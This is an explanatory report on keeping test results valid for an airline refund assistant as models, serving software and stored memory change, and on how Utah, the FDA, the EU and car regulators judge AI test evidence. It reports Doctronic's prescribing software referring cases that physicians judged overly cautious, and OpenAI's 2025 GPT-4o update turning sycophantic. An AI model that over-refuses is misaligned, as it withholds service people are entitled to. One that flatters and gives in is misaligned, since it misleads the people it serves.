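The refund assistant has the same weakness if it passes difficult cases to staff. Suppose it normally hands over 5% of its conversations, or about 137 a day. If a storm grounds the fleet, 20,000 customers write in one day, and 30% of them need a person, staff will receive 6,000 cases, more than six weeks' worth at the usual rate. Thousands of people would be left waiting, but an automated judge would pass every conversation because each handover may be the right decision.

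Neither the 3/*n* rule nor the Good-Turing estimate can bound this kind of failure from a sample of separate conversations, because the conversations on that day fail together. The airline would have to count days instead, and even 365 days without a bad one would be compatible with about three bad days a year. Before launch, the airline can learn more by replaying the busiest day in its records at several times the volume, with the real number of staff on duty.

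## How long a test result stays valid

A ceiling on bad conversations or bad days describes the refund assistant as it was during the tests. Any part of it can change afterwards, and the airline controls only some of the parts:

| Part | Who changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider | The company that rents out the model retires it |
| Serving software, which runs the model | The provider | An update sends some requests to different machines |
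| Safety filters | The provider | A new filter stops a conversation that mentions medicine |
| Instructions | The airline | Someone adds "keep replies short" |
| Tools | The airline or its suppliers | The booking system writes dates in a new format |
| Retrieved documents | The airline or its partners | The fare rules change |
| Stored memory | The assistant | It saves a note about one customer and reads it later |

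### What providers promise to keep fixed

An airline can ask its provider for one fixed version of a model, usually by a name that contains a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Developers call this pinning. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes fixed versions as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent, but the only name it lists for that model is undated. Anthropic's recent model names, such as claude-opus-5-5, have no date either. The airline can't tell from an undated name whether it will always refer to the same model.

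OpenAI deliberately changes which model some names refer to. Its *Changelog* records updates to the model called chat-latest in June, August and October 2026. The company recommends other models for commercial products.

Pinned versions expire too, because providers retire old models. OpenAI promises customers a minimum period of notice, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* contains a similar promise:

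| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generators | 3 months | GPT-Image-2: November 10, 2026 to February 10, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |

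OpenAI may give less notice for reasons of safety or legal compliance. It also gave only three months' notice, without explaining why, for the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it will shut down in January 2027. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is November 9, 2027, a year after release. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. An airline can therefore expect to replace its model every year or two, and may have only two months to test the replacement.

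If the airline has fine-tuned a model, the fine-tuned version disappears along with the original. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on January 6, 2027, so the airline couldn't repeat the training there. OpenAI also scheduled its service for running tests to shut down on November 30, 2026, so the airline has good reason to keep its own copy of its test cases.

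When a provider retires a model, requests to it normally fail, so the airline finds out. But an intermediary can hide the change. According to *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the automation company Make automatically moved customers from several retired GPT-4 models to GPT-4.1, while its menu could still show the old name.

Pinning also doesn't stop the serving software from changing. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how its software encoded images for these models. The model names stayed the same but the results improved, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the airline had tested the assistant on photographs of doctors' letters on September 24, its measured failure rate would have been out of date the next day. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra during agent work, using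 checks that can stop a conversation for review.

### Why the same message can get different answers

Even when no part of the system changes, the assistant may approve a request on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. This is called nondeterminism, and it arises in several steps:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose "approve" gets 60% and "decline" gets 40%.
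2. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At a temperature of 1, "approve" keeps its 60%. At 0.5 it rises to 69%, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.
3. The probabilities come from billions of additions of rounded numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same again and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.
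4. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, called the batch size, because the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches.
5. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first. Every later token then builds on that choice.

A model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that this happens mainly because other customers' traffic varies, not because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, which is the explanation engineers often give. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will give the same answers twice, but the airline can't see the other customers' requests.

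Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. The rewritten software is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster version of the fix.

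An airline that runs an open model on its own machines could use this fix. It would also have to keep the hardware the same, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can change the answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. An airline that rents a model has less control. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

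### Telling chance from change

Ordinary randomness in the assistant's answers doesn't invalidate a failure rate that the airline measured on a random sample. It affects test and real conversations alike, so the ceiling on the failure rate already allows for it. Making the assistant always give the same answer to the same input wouldn't make it more accurate, since it would repeat its mistakes, and customers would still word their requests differently.

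Test results from an old model put no upper bound on a new model's failure rate, because the test conversations were drawn from the old model's behaviour. Running the old model another 10,000 times would only give a more precise failure rate for that model.

To tell a real change from chance variation, the airline can measure how much one version's outcomes vary between runs. Suppose it runs the same 3,000 cases twice on the old version and 20 outcomes differ. If the new version differs from the old one on 22 cases, chance could explain the difference. If they differ on 60, the assistant has almost certainly changed, even if the total number of failures is the same. The airline should spread these runs over busy and quiet hours, because batch sizes vary with traffic and some faults appear only at certain sizes.

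### How earlier faults came to light

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. An airline's payment software could likewise reject a correct refund request because a new version of the model formatted it differently.

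In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. It thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. A refund assistant with the same fault might give in to any customer who insisted.

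Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 although the company hadn't replaced them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to its serving software:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
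- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
- On the same day, new code exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable token. It happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Anthropic began deploying a routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and finished rolling it out to its own platforms by September 16. It has since developed more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously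 on the live system.

The routing error also tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. At an airline, a few customers would have had one bad reply after another while most noticed nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model that made the company's coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. Customers who used the model directly were unaffected. First, Anthropic reduced how long the agent reasoned by default, after tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Second, it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn. This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Third, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final replies to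 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

User complaints prompted the investigation of all three faults. An airline could easily make the same mistakes, for example by telling its assistant to be brief. It could also miss a fault like the second one in testing, because simulated customers rarely pause for an hour to find a booking code. It would also get less help from users, because people who work with a coding agent every day can notice that it has got worse, but most airline customers ask for a refund too rarely to notice a change.

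### What a retest costs

OpenAI advises customers who are changing models to run representative requests on both and compare the results. The number of requests depends on how small a change the airline wants to notice. Let *p*₁ be the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. The airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real change. The number of conversations it needs for each version is about

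7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per version | Cost of testing both, at ten cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 | $56 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | $460 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | $1,540 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | $4,700 |

The airline can save money by running the same cases on both versions and looking only at those where the outcomes differ. Suppose the new version fails every case the old one failed and as many others, raising the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The airline would then need about 800 cases instead of 2,300. Nondeterminism reduces the saving, because some outcomes will differ by chance. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the airline would still need 2,300 cases.

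The formula also helps explain how Anthropic's routing error could last so long. Suppose it had affected 0.8% of the refund assistant's conversations and made one in ten of those fail. A failure rate of 1% would have risen to 1.08%, and the airline would have needed about 250,000 conversations per version to notice the increase, which is three months of its traffic. The airline would do better to look for direct signs of such faults, like characters from the wrong alphabet.

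Since providers can change their serving software without notice, the airline may want to run a test every week as well. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the airline would get two or three a year. Reducing that chance to 1% raises the number of conversations needed per test from 2,300 to about 3,400.

A retest that finds no difference doesn't show that the old ceiling on the failure rate holds for the new version, because a test with 80% power to detect a doubling misses a real one one time in five. If the airline only wants to claim again that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, it can skip the comparison and run 3,000 new conversations for $300. But the assistant is likely to get through them without a failure only if its true failure rate is well below 0.1%. The chance is 74% at a true rate of 0.01% and only 22% at 0.05%.

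### Which evidence survives a change

The test cases are the most expensive part of the airline's tests, and a new model doesn't affect them. The simulated bookings and correct refunds stay the same until the fare rules change. The description of customer traffic also remains useful unless customers write differently to the new assistant. The script that tried all 50,000 payment amounts tested ordinary code, so its result holds until somebody edits that code.

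Everything that depends on the model's replies needs new tests, including the attacks and the questions about insulin. The airline should also have people recheck the automated judge, whose error rates may differ for the new model. The inputs that the old model failed on are a sensible place to start, but a new model can pass all of them and fail on others.

Smaller changes can affect more replies than expected. If ordinary software chooses which fare rule the model reads, the airline can edit one rule and rerun only the cases that use it, plus a small random sample. But the model reads its instructions in every conversation, so adding a sentence about baggage to them can affect a reply about a cancelled flight.

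Richard and colleagues suggest deciding such questions in advance. An organisation can write rules stating which evidence each kind of update invalidates, or approve a limited range of changes beforehand, as regulators already allow for some medical devices. The airline might let its staff correct spelling in the instructions freely, but require 3,000 new conversations for any other edit. Evidence about attacks should expire on a fixed date, because attackers keep learning even if the assistant stays the same.

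### Change without an update

An assistant that saves notes from earlier conversations can start to behave differently even though nobody has updated it. Suppose a storm closes an airport in January and staff tell the assistant to waive the cancellation fee. It saves the note "waive the fee in bad weather". In March it reads the note and waives the fee for a customer who didn't want to travel in drizzle. The model, the instructions and the version number haven't changed, so nothing prompts the airline to repeat its tests.

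Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a military agent that tracks ships at sea from one officer's watch to the next. It passes on its guesses and observations without marking which is which. The refund assistant could likewise save "entitled to a medical exception" when the customer had only said that she felt ill. Evidence that memory changes behaviour in products is still limited. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

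The airline can measure the effect by keeping a copy of the assistant, including its memory, exactly as it was when it passed its tests. Every week, the airline gives the same sample of real requests to the copy and the live assistant. If their answers differ more often than the copy's own answers differ when it gets the same request twice, the stored notes are the likely cause, provided everything else is still the same. Running the live assistant with its memory switched off would help confirm this.

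Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because the assistant may already have copied it into a summary or used it in another note. Richard and colleagues also cite work in which a system kept old memories alongside corrected ones and couldn't distinguish which were current. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid for longer, but the assistant would stop learning about its customers.

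If the assistant reads a note only when it talks to the customer concerned, a mistake in the note can affect only that customer's refunds. A shared note, like the one about bad weather, can cause thousands of failures on the same day. The simplest remedy is to let the assistant remember facts about a single customer, such as a preferred language, and to keep general rules in the instructions, where staff can test each change before it reaches customers.

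## What regulators accept as test evidence

An airline can launch a refund assistant without permission and decide for itself how many tests are enough, but a company whose software prescribes medicine has to persuade a regulator that its testing is sufficient. Utah has gone further than most governments in letting such software treat real patients, and it publishes the conditions for doing so.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that licenses a profession can together set aside a state rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the usual path to approval. Outside clinicians review the proposal, the company revises it, and physicians then check the software's decisions on real patients, closely at first and less closely as results come in.

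### Three prescribing pilots

Doctronic's pilot most resembles the refund assistant, because patients talk with the software and it can take only a few actions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

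Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's app starts treatment, but only for milder acne in adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and the app chooses from a short list of creams and gels.

The conditions for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and those for Legion from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For Nolla, the table combines the state's FAQ with the company's announcement, as reported by Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*:

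| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians then review a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
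| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure given | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
| Other conditions | The office's approval | | No serious adverse events, no missed "hard stops", written state approval |

Accounts of Nolla's review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician reviews decisions daily in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The state requires weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample in the third.

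The airline has no real traffic to test on before launch, a problem that Doctronic's review of prescriptions before they go out would solve. Doctronic's first 250 patients were real people asking for renewals, and reviewers could catch a wrong decision before it reached a pharmacy. The airline could likewise have staff check the assistant's first 3,000 conversations before any reply or payment went out. At two minutes each, that would take about 100 hours of staff time.

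### What 500 clean cases would show

If physicians find nothing wrong with Nolla's prescriptions for 500 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/*n* rule. After the first 100 patients, it could be as high as 3%. The airline would get a lower ceiling, 0.1%, from 3,000 clean tests, but Nolla's ceiling comes from real patients using the app, so it doesn't depend on a simulator.

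Nolla can still advance if physicians disagree with 5% of its prescriptions. That would be 25 of 500, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7%, or five of 100, which is compatible with a rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 8%, the app would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on a sample of 100. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the threshold shouldn't be hard for the company to meet.

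Five hundred patients are too few to test the condition of no serious adverse events. If an acne cream caused a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 would have one. What doctors already know about these creams gives the state better grounds for expecting few serious reactions.

Nolla must also catch every hard stop, meaning any condition that should make the software refuse or call a physician. Hard stops include pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne and being under 18. If 5% of applicants have one of these conditions, a test on 500 applicants would include only 25 of them. The app could catch all 25 and still miss up to 11% of hard stops in wider use. The company could learn more by testing the app on a few thousand invented patients with known hard stops, as the airline can with bereavement claims.

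Some of Nolla's limits need much less evidence of this kind. The app isn't allowed to prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. Ordinary code can enforce this by refusing every product that isn't on the list, just as the airline's payment system refuses anything over $500. A limit on severity is harder to enforce. If the app judges severity from the same face scan it uses to choose a treatment, one misreading could lead it both to choose the wrong cream and to let the patient past the hard stop.

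In the third stage, physicians review only a sample of prescriptions. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. The first two stages take up at least 12 weeks of the one-year pilot, so the third could run for about nine months and include nine wrong prescriptions. With a 10% sample, reviewers would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one of them. Physicians also review every reported side effect and every case the app hands over, so errors that patients notice are more likely to be found than errors they don't.

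### Agreement with physicians as a pass mark

Doctronic has published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software referred the other 28% to a physician, who agreed with the referral in 69% of those cases and called the software overly cautious in the rest. Together, these figures give an overall agreement rate of about 85%. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

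When a reviewer didn't approve a renewal, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. This figure favors the software, because the second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned. If a second physician had also checked the 91% that the first approved, and questioned them at the same rate, both would have approved only about 83% of all cases.

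The 91% score would have been below the pass mark for either of the other pilots. But slides from the State of Utah report that the physician reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest score possible. No software could reliably agree with its reviewers 99% of the time if two reviewers would give different answers in one case out of 20.

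Legion's pass marks could have this problem. To exceed 99% on 1,000 requests, the software can have at most nine disagreements with reviewers. If its true disagreement rate were 1%, it would pass only 46% of the time. Legion could improve its chances by making the software's decisions better, but also by giving reviewers a detailed protocol that leaves less room for judgement, or by having the software pass every doubtful case to a person. Utah wants the last of these. Its agreements treat handing over a case as the software working properly, and the state tries to write them so that a company gains nothing from fewer handovers.

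A disagreement may also be harmless, or not an error at all. If a physician wants to ask one more question about a stable blood-pressure prescription, that counts as much as spotting a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctronic therefore rates the risk of each disagreement. In its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These ratings matter more for patient safety than the 91%, but they come from Doctronic's own analysis.

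Physicians may also agree too readily with a recommendation to renew if they see it before forming an opinion, especially late in a long list. The airline's staff would face the same temptation. The airline could check for this by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many its staff approve.

### Counting each kind of medicine separately

Doctronic's list originally held about 190 medicines. Under the signed agreement, the first phase could end after 250 patients, an average of just over one per medicine, regardless of which medicines they took. If eye drops made up 4% of renewals, the sample would contain about ten eye-drop renewals, and ten correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

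The state later changed this rule. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions within that group. If none of the 250 is wrong, the ceiling on the group's error rate is 1.2%. No other pilot comes as close to requiring coverage of every kind of input, but this rule requires much more review. With ten groups, the minimum would rise from 250 prescriptions to 2,500, and the rarest group might take years to finish.

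A group can still be too broad. The original list placed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that needs careful monitoring, in the same cardiovascular class as common cholesterol tablets. If the state's groups follow those classes, a cardiovascular group could reach 250 with almost entirely common drugs. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with a headache medicine containing butalbital. This fixes the problem for those two drugs by narrowing the job, but recognizing the need for it took a clinician's knowledge of the drugs, not a test result.

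### Who checks the results, and what happens after a change

The companies' own physicians do most of the reviewing. Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of renewals it approved and refused, the rates of agreement, complaints, and a random sample of cases. The state audits the main figures and has commissioned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. Newer applicants will also have to pass technical checks by outside evaluators before approval.

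An outside team attacked Doctronic's software and found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", which is a judgement about honest patients. It also noted that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled drugs, which limits what a dishonest patient could obtain. The state has not published the attacks' success rate.

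Utah's published rules on incidents are stricter for Nolla than for Doctronic. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's signed agreement also requires it to report complaints and adverse outcomes, but sets no 24-hour deadline and no automatic return to full review. Doctronic needs written approval to change the procedures in its agreement, but those procedures already provide for continuous improvement, including using clinical outcomes to further train the software. The agreement doesn't restart the 250-patient review when the model changes.

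After seeing how often physicians called the software overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The additional approvals would come from cases that the current version refers to a person, which are probably harder than average. The 91% agreement rate covers only renewals that the current version approves, so it may not hold for the additional ones. It would be sensible to require physicians to approve the first few hundred of these in advance.

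### Objections to Utah's approach

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials replied the next day that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). They declined to suspend it but invited the board to look at the data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

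The officials' answer is good for the first phase but doesn't deal with what comes later. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that in designs like this human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's method "a flawed regulatory playbook". The arithmetic partly supports these critics. A thousand clean reviews limit the error rate to 0.3%, and after that a sample of 5% to 10% will miss most of the remaining errors. But Utah doesn't propose ending review altogether, and permanent review of every renewal would remove most of the reason for using the software. Whether an undetected error rate of a few in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the medicine, and Doctronic's list includes both vitamin D and a blood thinner.

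The state also relies on someone being accountable when things go wrong. A licensed physician's name is on each prescription, the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients can still sue. This protection is incomplete, because in Doctronic's case the licensing agency agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled. Insurance and lawsuits compensate patients after an injury and give the company a reason to look for errors that the state's sample would miss.

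### Federal rules and pre-agreed changes

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device under federal law, and whether it therefore needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. For now, the state's conditions determine how much evidence these companies need.

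When the FDA does review AI software, the manufacturer states what the device is for, tests it on data that should resemble the intended patients, and proposes the level of performance it considers good enough. The agency then weighs the results against the risks of that use, rather than holding every product to a single failure rate. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to report the uncertainty in their results and to break the results down by patient group, since a good average could hide poor performance in one group.

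The FDA has a more developed answer than Utah to the problem of updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

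If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided each one passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

This suits a model that a company retrains every few months on new scans, because the task and the test stay the same, but it suits a rented language model less well. An airline could agree in advance to run 3,000 new conversations whenever its provider replaces the model, but its plan couldn't describe the change itself, because nobody knows what the replacement will do differently until it arrives.

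The FDA's digital health advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to medical devices that use generative AI. It discussed how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. A second meeting a year later covered generative AI for mental health. In Britain, the medicines regulator's AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, lets companies work out with officials what evidence an AI device should have. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, whereas a company in Utah's programme can treat patients.

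### Thresholds in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes close to writing the sampling view into law. Article 9 requires developers to test "high-risk" systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must also state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

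Neither article contains a numerical threshold, so a developer could choose 99% or 99.9%, but would have to justify it by the system's purpose and the harm it could do. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the developer also runs the tests and assesses its own compliance. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's plans, a system that keeps learning after release doesn't need one for changes that the developer described in the original assessment.

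The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months because of delays to the technical standards meant to turn such general wording into practical requirements.

Customer service isn't on the high-risk list, so a European airline could launch its refund assistant without meeting either article. Its main duty under the Act would be to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine. It could still borrow the idea of setting a threshold before testing. If an airline runs 3,000 conversations, finds 12 failures and only then decides that 0.5% is acceptable, it has measured the failure rate but hasn't tested the assistant against a standard chosen independently of the result.

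Singapore has tried voluntary testing instead. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which reported in 2025, paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested whole applications in their actual settings, not just the underlying models. One lesson was that companies shouldn't expect to have suitable test data at the start, a problem the airline also has with its old chat logs.

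### How approval of driverless cars compares

Regulators of automated vehicles ask for several kinds of evidence. California requires a safety case and 100,000 test miles, half of them with a safety driver. The European approval rules of 2022 require an audit of the manufacturer's safety argument, tests on tracks and public roads, and safety reports from the manufacturer once the vehicles are in service.

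Unlike the medical and general AI rules, the European rules also include a numerical target. The indicative target for market introduction is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 30 million hours without a death to show that a vehicle meets this target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the regulator only by argument and simulation, with driving as partial support, though the target makes the argument more precise.

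A physician who approves each prescription before it goes out has much the same role as a safety driver, but has more time to catch a mistake. A prescription can wait an hour for review, whereas a safety driver may have a second to notice that the car hasn't detected a pedestrian. Utah can therefore collect its early evidence on the finished product with less danger to the public than a carmaker can.

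Carmakers are ahead in other ways. They can define road types and weather with instruments, and have large collections of traffic scenarios to test against. American regulators also receive crash reports in a standard form, which let the insurance researchers check Waymo's safety record themselves. Utah requires monthly reports from each company, but two companies' agreement rates are hard to compare when one treats acne, the other renews antidepressants, and each uses its own physicians.

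Regulators also learn much more after release from Waymo's cars than from a small medical pilot. The cars add millions of miles a month across several cities, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles will soon appear. A pilot with a few hundred patients could end before a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 appears. If Utah extends such a pilot because no faults appeared in a year, it will be relying mainly on the medicines being safe and the rules being strict.

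### What takes the place of proof of coverage

None of these bodies requires a company to prove that its tests cover everything the system could receive. The closest requirements concern kinds of input: Utah's case count for each group of medicines, the results by patient group that the FDA asks for, and the traffic scenarios in driving approval. Where a regulator sets a numerical pass mark, as Utah does for Nolla and Legion, the number of cases supports an error rate of between a few in 1,000 and several in 100.

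Regulators accept such weak statistical evidence because they control the consequences in other ways. Utah excludes controlled drugs, emergencies and unstable patients from its prescribing pilots, and it can end a pilot at any time. The state says it is less willing to test software on patients when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes a few weeks of irritated skin, so a ceiling of 0.6% may be adequate. The same 500 clean cases would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 200 if the software chose it wrongly.
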